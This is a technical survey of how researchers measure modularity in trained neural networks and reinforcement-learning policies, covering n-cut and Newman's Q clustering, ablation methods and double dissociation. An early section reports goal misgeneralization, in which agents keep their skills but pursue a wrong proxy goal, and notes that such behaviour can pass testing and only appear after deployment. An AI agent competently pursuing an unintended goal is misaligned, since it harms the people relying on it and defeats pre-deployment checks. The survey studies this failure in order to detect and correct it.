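# Measuring modularity in trained neural networks and reinforcement-learning policies

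## Modules, policies, goals and capabilities

A neural network is modular to the extent that it divides into parts that are connected mostly internally, or into parts that do separate jobs. Engineers build some networks out of modules, but most networks begin as uniform layers with random weights, and any division into parts arises unplanned during training. Researchers look for such divisions by clustering the weights, grouping neurons by their activity, disabling parts of the network to see what fails, or extracting the few weights that a single task needs.

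Interest in modularity comes partly from the behaviour of some reinforcement-learning agents, which keep their skills in unfamiliar settings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This raises the question of whether an agent's goals and capabilities occupy different parts of its network.

### Neurons, layers and policies

An artificial neuron takes a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

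Networks that process images usually have convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights slides across the picture and computes the same feature at every position. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations called a channel. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights). About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations per image.

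In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the function that takes an observation and gives a probability for each available action. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that trains two functions together, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, so it alone picks actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action went better or worse than expected. In these agents, the actor and critic are separate small networks on top of one shared stack of convolutional layers, which processes images for both.

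### Three senses of "module"

Researchers use "module" in at least three senses. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and few or weak connections to the rest of the network. Researchers can identify one from the weights alone.

Other researchers group neurons that are active together. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) look for modules within a single layer, and one of their methods groups neurons whose responses rise and fall together across inputs. Neurons in the same layer of a plain feedforward network are not directly connected, so connections between them cannot define these modules.

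In the functional sense, a module is a part that does one job. Showing this requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means disabling or overwriting part of the network and measuring how its behaviour changes. The strongest result is a double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain injuries, in which damage to one part impairs job A but spares job B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Many papers also call groups of neurons "functional" when they are active together, but such a group doesn't necessarily do one job. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) uses a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson: a speedometer tracks a car's speed closely, but looking at it tells you little about what moves the car.

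Béna and Goodman also describe a small network that is modular in its wiring but hardly at all in its function. It has two groups of 25 neurons. Every neuron connects to all the others in its own group, but only a fraction *p* of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the groups exists. Each group receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the two digits are both even or both odd, the network must name one of them; otherwise it must name the other. Both the task and the wiring favour a division of labour in which each group recognizes its own digit and sends the other a single bit, odd or even.

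A standard score for structural modularity, Q, takes the share of connections that fall inside groups and subtracts the share that random wiring would put there. In this network the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*) and random wiring would give one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2.

Q is 0 when the groups are fully interconnected and approaches 0.5 as they separate. When 11% of the possible connections between groups are present, Q is 0.40, or 80% of its maximum.

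To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman trained a small extra network to read the digits from both groups, silenced one group, and recorded how much worse the network read them. They also used two measures that do not involve ablation. All three showed only weak specialization even at Q above 0.4, then rose steeply as Q neared its maximum. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports the same pattern in an earlier version with groups of 100 neurons. There, two of three measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49, which means fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups, or about a hundred in each direction. A hundred connections can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, so each group could still receive a good deal of information about the other's digit.

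The reverse also happens. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network at the next time step, on eleven small cognitive tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. In networks whose neurons use a smooth, saturating function (tanh), most neurons contributed to both tasks. When the researchers assigned neurons to tasks and ablated each set, the index of double dissociation was 0.00.

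Saha and colleagues then searched for directions in activation space that each combine many neurons. Ablating the directions they found by rotating this space gave an index of 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. So the tasks used partly separable mechanisms, even though few neurons were specific to either task. Some of the gain is expected from a freer search, since the method looks for directions that suffice for each task. But they tested on data not used in the search, and 0.47 is not far below the 0.59 to 0.73 they measured in networks where single neurons do specialize. Checking neurons one at a time can therefore miss functional modules.

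### Two agents that pursued the wrong thing

The agents that prompted the question about goals come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level, so an agent cannot succeed just by memorizing levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin could be in any reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin, sometimes running into it by accident, and went on to the end of the level.

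Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. Higher percentages made the agent run past the coin less often at test time, and even 2% made this much rarer.

Their maze agent learned to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still walked to the corner. Mini and colleagues later examined a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and its behaviour is more mixed. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent has to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. The same network thus heads for different places in different mazes, and it solves the maze either way.

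Koch and colleagues called these cases objective robustness failures. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues adopted the name goal misgeneralization, which has stuck, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent's skills fail to carry over, so it doesn't competently pursue anything. Their example of capability failure is a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast.

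*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later turned the explanation into a theorem. Here the proxy goal is reaching the corner or the end of the level, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing it reduces reward. If reward is scaled so that no level gives more than 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some distance ε of the optimal reward, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy policy. In the original CoinRun training, α was zero or very close to it, so preferring the coin earned the agent little or no extra reward.

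The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization can happen under these conditions but does not give its probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. These tend to be the levels where the proxy and true goals diverge. In gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always remove it.

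It is harder to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Koch and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star, which suggests that it relied more on colour than on shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes, and these agents tended to rely more on shape.

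The preferences in Brown and Young's agents were still orderly. Brown and Young had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, fitted one score per object for each agent, and used the scores to predict choices left out of the fitting. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time. The training did not require this consistency, since the agents had only learned to reach one object at a time. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different object.

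### Goals, capabilities and beliefs

All of this evidence is about behaviour, but it suggests how the network might work inside. If the same maze-solving skill serves two destinations, perhaps one part of the network sets the destination and another supplies the skill. Such a division is a goal/capability boundary.

Behaviour alone cannot show that a policy's goal is separate from its capabilities. A CoinRun policy might consist of many rules such as "jump right when there is a gap ahead", each with rightward motion built in. From the outside it would look like a skilled agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level, but no part of it would represent that goal.

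The usual definitions allow both possibilities. Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. By this account an agent's goals are the capabilities it displays without tuning, and Shah and colleagues say that the agent need not represent a goal internally.

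Slightly different working definitions help with questions about parts of a network. A goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour tends towards across many situations, including new ones. A capability is something the agent can do in pursuit of more than one outcome, such as jumping over obstacles or finding a path. Evidence for a boundary between goals and capabilities would be a double dissociation, in which changing one part of the network changes the agent's goal but leaves its skill intact, and damaging another part impairs the skill whatever the goal.

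A third term, belief, is needed to keep the other two apart. An agent's beliefs are what it represents about its situation, such as where the walls and the cheese are. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a long-standing design for software agents in which beliefs are the agent's view of its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Using the word does not imply that the agent has a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends generalized versions of belief and desire partly because they avoid the debate over whether AI systems have minds.

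Beliefs in this sense can be measured. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate text versions of grid mazes, and trained probes, small models that predict some fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. A wrong belief can also cause failure, since an agent that misplaces the cheese on its internal map will walk the wrong way even if its goal is to reach the cheese.

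Goals are especially easy to confuse with beliefs in experiments that edit a network. Suppose a researcher overwrites a few activations in a maze agent and the agent walks to a new square. The edit may have changed what the agent pursues, or it may equally have changed the agent's representation of where the cheese is, while the agent still pursues cheese. Both count as retargeting, which means making an agent competently pursue a different target by changing a small part of its activations or weights, but only the first would show that the researcher had found the goal.

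An agent that loses its skills in a new setting mostly causes accidents, but Koch and colleagues observe that one that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to follow a partner that knew the right route. When it was paired with a partner that always took a wrong route, it kept following and collected a large negative reward, whereas acting at random would usually have earned a reward of zero or one.

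Testing cannot rule out such behaviour, because an agent may behave as intended in every test and still pursue something else after deployment. If an agent's goals were stored in separate parts of its network, researchers could read them before deployment and correct a wrong one without retraining its skills. But when goals and skills share the same weights, editing one will tend to damage the other, and developers have to rely on more varied training, such as placing the coins at random.

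## Clusters in the graph of weights

The most direct way to look for separate parts in a network is to examine its weights without running it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats the weights as a graph of nodes and edges and measures how cleanly an algorithm can cut that graph into groups. It replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The method measures only structural modularity, so a group it finds may not do a distinct job.

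### From weights to a score

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. In its graph, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An undirected edge connects each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so −3 counts as much as 3. The graph leaves out biases, the constants added to each neuron's input.

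In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden layers. A small grid of weights links each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Filan and colleagues leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

They score a division of the graph by its normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, they add up the weight of the edges that leave it and divide the total by the group's volume, which is the total edge weight attached to its neurons. An edge inside the group counts twice in the volume, once for each end. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all groups, and a low n-cut means a clusterable network.

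Suppose neurons a1 and a2 feed neurons b1 and b2. The weights from a1 to b1 and from a2 to b2 are 3, and the other two weights are 1, so every neuron has a total edge weight of 4. If a1 is grouped with b1 and a2 with b2, each group has a volume of 8, and edges with a total weight of 2 leave it. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping by layer instead puts every edge between the groups and gives 8/8 + 8/8 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups.

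The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that an edge leads out of a group, if we pick the group at random and then pick one of the edge ends attached to it with probability proportional to edge weight. In the example, this probability is 0.25. Some texts halve the n-cut, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for large graphs. Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering, using an algorithm that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik published in 2000 for dividing images into regions. It starts from the matrix

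L = I − D⁻¹A,

where I is the identity matrix, A lists the edge weights between all pairs of neurons, and D⁻¹ divides each neuron's row by its total edge weight. The entries of D⁻¹A are the probabilities of a random walk that steps from neuron to neuron and prefers heavy edges. A good group is one that such a walk seldom leaves.

The algorithm then computes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and neurons that are strongly connected to each other tend to get similar numbers. These k numbers are the neuron's coordinates, and the standard method k-means groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. In the example, the first eigenvector assigns 1 to all four neurons. The second, with eigenvalue 0.5, assigns 1 to a1 and b1 and −1 to a2 and b2, so k-means separates the two pairs.

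The approximation is not guaranteed to be close to the best n-cut. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes ladder-shaped graphs that a closely related algorithm always cuts lengthwise, through many rungs, when cutting two edges would divide the ladder just as evenly. A network's best n-cut can therefore be lower than the one the algorithm finds. Filan and colleagues use k = 12 throughout their main experiments.

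### How Newman's Q differs

The score Q, which the previous section used for a network of two groups, comes from the work of Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman on communities in networks. For weighted edges and any number of groups, this surplus over chance is

Q = Σ [inside/T − (volume/T)²],

where T is the volume of the whole graph and "inside" is the part of a group's volume that comes from edges within the group. In the four-neuron example T is 16. Each correct pair has 6 units inside and a volume of 8, so Q is 2 × (6/16 − 1/4) = 0.25. Grouping by layer gives −0.5.

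The subtracted term is a null model, a comparison network without any modular structure. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* (Newman, 2006) uses one that connects nodes at random but keeps each node's expected total the same. Lange and colleagues point out that without this term, the best division would always put every node in one group.

Q and the n-cut are close relatives. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) sets out a known result that the n-cut is equivalent to a version of Q in which each group's surplus over chance is divided by its volume. With the definitions used here,

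n-cut = (k − 1) − Σ (inside − expected)/volume.

For the example, the formula gives 1 − 2 × (6 − 4)/8 = 0.5. A division with no more weight inside its groups than chance predicts has a score of k − 1, so the baseline for twelve groups is 11.

Researchers can use Q to choose the number of groups, since a division scores well only if it beats chance. With the n-cut they have to fix k in advance, because a single group containing everything would have a perfect score of 0. Q's usual null model, however, does not account for layers. In the example, the expected weight between a1 and a2 is 1, although neurons in the same layer cannot connect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which studies reinforcement-learning policies, reports that Louvain, a common algorithm for maximizing Q, had to be adapted because it produced groups that spanned too few layers.

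### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues call a network's n-cut its absolute clusterability. This number can be misleading on its own, because some sets of weights are easy to cut however they are arranged. For example, a network in which 90% of the weights are zero has few edges to cut.

To measure relative clusterability, researchers randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network the same way as the trained one, and repeat this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies, its arrangement of weights is unusual at about the 2% level.

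The four-neuron network shows why size matters here. The weights 3, 3, 1 and 1 can be placed on its four edges in six ways. In two of them, the 3s are on edges that share no neuron, and the best n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, both 3s touch the same neuron, and the best n-cut is 16/15, or about 1.07. One shuffle in three therefore matches the original's n-cut, so comparing a network this small with its shuffles cannot give convincing evidence of modularity. A network with thousands of weights has so many arrangements that even a slight regularity can stand out.

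Shuffling keeps the layers and the exact set of weights but changes each neuron's total weight. Newman's null model keeps each neuron's total weight in expectation, but not the layers or the exact set of weights. A network in which a few neurons have larger weights than the rest can therefore score differently on the two tests.

### Results for image classifiers

The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), with five runs for each training method. They measured each network before and after pruning, which gradually set the smallest weights to zero, up to 90% of all weights, while training continued. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

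The untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. The table shows averages for some of the trained networks. VGG is a larger convolutional design, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Network, data and training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
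| MLP, MNIST, pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of these MLPs, mostly by making the graph sparse, since the shuffles of pruned networks also scored lower. Dropout widened the gap between the network and its shuffles, from 0.30 to 0.90 in the pruned MNIST networks. This was unexpected, because dropout should encourage each neuron to depend on many others in case some are dropped. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.

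Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights among the positions that pruning had left. The resulting networks were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles but less clusterable than the trained network. Both the choice of which weights to remove and the arrangement of the remaining weights therefore made the groups easier to separate.

Even the best of these MLPs were far from modular in the everyday sense. An n-cut of 8.35 with twelve groups means about 70% of the edge weight attached to a typical group leads out of it, compared with about 92% for a random division. The 2020 version, which used four groups and 320 shuffles, describes its networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than untrained or shuffled ones. In that version, only one of ten MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable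 than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

Penalties on large weights gave inconsistent results. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, produced MLPs far less clusterable than their shuffles, whose average n-cut after pruning was only 2.72. A likely reason is that the penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling then scatters the large weights, which creates pairs of neurons joined by one strong edge and only weakly connected to the rest of the network. These pairs are easy to cut off as groups. If so, the poor result is due more to the shuffles than to the trained network. An L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, had mixed effects.

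Small convolutional networks, with three layers of 64 channels, were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks trained with an L2 penalty were the exception. Before pruning, all of them were more clusterable than their shuffles on both datasets, but this advantage disappeared after pruning. Among the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, only those with both dropout and pruning were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles. People normally train VGGs on this dataset with dropout but without pruning, so the finding does not cover typical VGGs.

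Filan and colleagues also tested six unpruned networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, comparing each with 100 shuffles. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their shuffles, though the differences were often small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, about 1.4% below its shuffles' average of 4.185, but the shuffles varied by only about 0.001. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so its low score comes almost entirely from its design, in which parallel branches process the same input, rather than from training.

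### Whether the task shapes the clusters

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things. They built "halves" datasets, in which each picture is two narrowed images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to the same class, which the network has to name. In the "diff" version, the images come from random classes, and the answer is the sum of the two class numbers modulo 10. A network could solve this by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end.

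The MLPs trained on the "diff" version had n-cuts further below those of their shuffles. On pruned MNIST networks, the gap was 0.72 for "diff" and 0.11 for "same". On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, but the "diff" networks had a higher n-cut than the "same" networks.

The convolutional networks trained on "stack" datasets, which put the two images in separate input channels, because these networks treat all positions in an image alike. The "diff" networks were somewhat more clusterable than the "same" networks. After pruning, however, no network in either version was more clusterable than all of its shuffles.

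In a further experiment, MLPs that learned to compute 512 polynomials from a few shared terms were strongly clusterable, with an n-cut of 8.01 after pruning, against 9.30 for their shuffles. But in another experiment, training on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines did not increase clusterability. The n-cuts of these networks fell between those of networks trained only on digits and those of networks trained only on lines. They should have been lower if the networks had developed separate regions for the two kinds of picture.

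Networks can become clusterable when they learn a task that has no meaningful parts, which makes any link between clusters and meaningful subtasks harder to defend. As a control, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on pictures of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 pictures, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000, networks without dropout memorized every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their n-cut after pruning averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles. They were about as clusterable as networks that had learned to read digits.

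The 2020 version tested whether the groups mattered by disabling the neurons of one group in one layer at a time, in a Fashion-MNIST network with ten groups. A set of neurons counted as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer and if disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size in the same layer did. Some sets passed, but many were too small or reduced accuracy too little. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan's later doctoral thesis, reports further tests and similarly concludes that some, but not all, of the groups that clustering finds are important and respond to consistent features of the input.

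### What can distort the score

Very small groups can produce a spuriously low n-cut. Some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero because a few tiny groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. These groups and the large remainder each add almost nothing to the sum. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the published averages for L2 leave out these cases.

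When tiny groups do have outside connections, the n-cut favours groups of similar volume. In the arrangement of the four-neuron network where both of a1's edges have weight 3 and both of a2's have weight 1, cutting off a2 alone severs a weight of 2, while dividing the network into pairs severs 4. The n-cut is still lower for the pairs, at 1.07 against 1.14, because a2's volume is so small. This preference stops the method from just cutting off single neurons, but it also counts against any real module that is much smaller than the others.

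The result also depends on k, the number of groups. Pruned MLPs usually scored better than their shuffled versions with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none of the 40 networks did with two. This is plausibly because the best way to halve a deep network is to separate its early layers from its late ones, which cuts only one set of weights. If the five sets of weights in these MLPs had equal total weight, a cut through the middle set would score 0.4, and the measured values were between 0.31 and 0.33. Shuffling weights within layers hardly changes the score of such a cut, so trained and shuffled networks score alike.

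Later researchers have tried to avoid fixing k by hand. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sets the number of clusters from the position of the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest Q. It also takes the direction of each connection into account and computes Q separately for positive and negative weights, so a strong inhibitory weight inside a group lowers the score, whereas it would raise the score in the graphs of Filan and colleagues.

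The n-cut also depends on the scale of individual neurons' weights, which can change without changing what the network computes. Many networks use neurons that replace negative sums with zero and leave other sums as they are. Dividing such a neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's outputs. If a2 in the example were such a neuron, its outgoing weights would rise from 1 and 3 to 10 and 30, and the n-cut of the four neurons would rise from 0.5 to about 0.80.

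Filan and colleagues corrected for this only when they trained networks to be clusterable, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut just by rescaling weights. They did so by holding the overall size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights constant. The 2025 work on Poisson noise also rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a common length before clustering.

### Objections to graph measures, and their uses

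Some researchers consider such scores ad hoc because they come from graph theory and ignore what passes along the edges. For example, a neuron whose bias keeps its output at zero for every input can still have large weights, so the graph treats it as strongly connected. On this view, modularity should concern how much information the parts of a network exchange when it runs, and weights are at best a rough proxy for that.

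The objection is right about what the n-cut means, and the random-label experiment supports it. But a measure of information flow requires a choice of inputs, and testing many possible divisions by intervening on the running network takes a lot of compute. The n-cut needs no inputs and no list of tasks. This is especially useful for agents, because nobody can list in advance the situations in which an agent might pursue the wrong goal.

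Changing what the edges represent does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) replaces raw weights with a graph of interactions between features, then looks for modules in it. The researchers hoped to find one module per frequency in small models that compute with several distinct frequencies. They succeeded in some models but concluded that their method did not work reliably.

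Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also need a different graph. Their components write to and read from a shared channel, the residual stream, so most pairs of components have no weights directly connecting them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores each connection by how closely the directions one component writes to align with the directions another reads from. The score's chance level is known exactly, so it doesn't have to be estimated by shuffling. Computing the map on one consumer graphics card takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and 11 minutes for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

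In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the original method, with twelve groups, to the MLP blocks of an image-classification transformer. The n-cut was on average 0.27 lower than in shuffled copies, which extends the ImageNet finding to a newer architecture. Removing 70% of the weights doubled this gap to 0.54, and removing 90% raised it to 1.03. Further training without pruning left it at 0.27. When Zhang kept the pattern of removed weights fixed and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33, so most of the added modularity came from which weights were removed.

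Zhang then tested whether the more modular networks also computed in a simpler way. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of internal activations that could reproduce the network's decision about that class with all other activations held at their average values. These sets contained 15.0% of the activations in the original network and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned networks, where they overlapped at least as much between classes. Structural modularity had risen up to fourfold without any gain in functional modularity. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's findings in small networks, which specialized only weakly until their two groups were almost separate.

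At least one of Wang's communities of attention heads, the components that move information between words, corresponded to a function. It contained all five heads known to copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ablating this community reduced the model's ability to copy in this way by 94.7%. A double dissociation would also require a second community whose loss damages some other ability but leaves copying intact.

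## Groups of neurons that respond alike or matter together

Researchers have to run the network to find out whether strongly connected neurons also share a function. They can compare how neurons respond to many inputs, or ablate a group of neurons and measure how much the network's performance drops.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

Lange and colleagues divide measures of similarity between neurons into upstream measures, which compare how neurons respond to inputs, and downstream measures, which compare how they affect the network's output. For example, two neurons that respond identically to every image are alike by upstream measures, but they are unrelated by downstream measures if one raises the network's score for "3" and the other raises its score for "8".

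The simplest upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations,

S_ij = |Σ (h_i(x) − h̄_i)(h_j(x) − h̄_j)| / (K − 1),

where h_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, h̄_i is its average, and the sum runs over K inputs. Another, input sensitivity, lists how much each neuron's activation changes with each input pixel and takes the dot product of the two lists.

Output sensitivity is a downstream measure. Each neuron has a list of how much each of the network's outputs changes when its activation changes slightly, and the similarity of two neurons is again the dot product of their lists. In the example, the lists for the outputs "3" and "8" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the similarity is 0. The other downstream measure is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to both activations, which is how much the effect of changing one neuron on the loss depends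 on the other. Lange and colleagues average all these derivative measures over the inputs and take absolute values.

They also use a version of each measure divided by √(S_ii S_jj), so that a few highly variable neurons do not dominate, which makes eight measures. For each one, they treat the similarities between neurons in a layer as edge weights and search for the grouping with the highest Q, which also determines the number of groups.

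Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with varying amounts of dropout or weight penalties. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, most clearly on the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, so Q rose because the contrast between groups became sharper. They conclude that dropout makes neurons near-copies of each other, perhaps so that when one drops out, another still carries its information. The same redundancy may explain why dropout made the weights of Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. The effect was much weaker in wider networks.

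### Comparing two groupings

To check whether two measures find the same modules, researchers need a score for the agreement between two groupings. A common choice is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of items. Let n_ij be the number of neurons in group i of the first grouping and group j of the second, and let a_i and b_j be the sizes of those groups. Writing C(m) = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among m items,

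both = Σ C(n_ij), A = Σ C(a_i), B = Σ C(b_j), N = C(n),

where n is the total number of neurons. So "both" counts the pairs that the two groupings both put together, A and B count the pairs that each puts together, and N counts all pairs. Then

ARI = (both − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

The term AB/N is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance, given the group sizes.

Suppose an upstream measure groups six neurons as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a downstream measure groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the N = 15 possible pairs, A = 6 are together in the upstream grouping, B = 7 are together in the downstream grouping, and four are together in both. The expected number of shared pairs by chance is 42/15 = 2.8, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Agreement would look higher without the correction for chance, because the groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike.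 The ARI can also be negative. If the downstream groups were {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, no pair would be together in both groupings and the ARI would be about −0.36.

Lange and colleagues used a different score, which runs from 0 to 1, and report similar results with the alternatives they tried. The upstream measures grouped neurons in largely similar ways, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. This also held in wider and deeper networks.

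If a layer has several almost equally good groupings, the disagreement between measures would mean little. To test this, Lange and colleagues took pairs of measures and scored the groups found with one using the similarities from the other, and the division between the families remained. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, but agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Digit recognition may have no natural parts, so the two families could agree better on tasks that have them.

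In some networks, units' responses do indicate how much the units matter. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports an experiment that silenced the units in an image network that responded most selectively to faces. The correlation between unit activations and the change in recognition accuracy was −0.61, so the units' responses predicted the damage fairly well.

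### What replaces the missing activation

The effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value from another, randomly chosen input.

If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training. Setting it to 5 keeps the value within its usual range and removes only the variation between inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the chosen inputs. If all of these are addition problems, the network still receives the information that the task is addition.

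Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm performance. Deletion removes information the network needs, while spoofing inserts false information, for example by making a later layer treat the input as a different one. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that damages performance least, which they find by training.

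They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that end by naming a person. For example, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model should name John. For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Most of the importance that the usual methods measured therefore came from spoofing.

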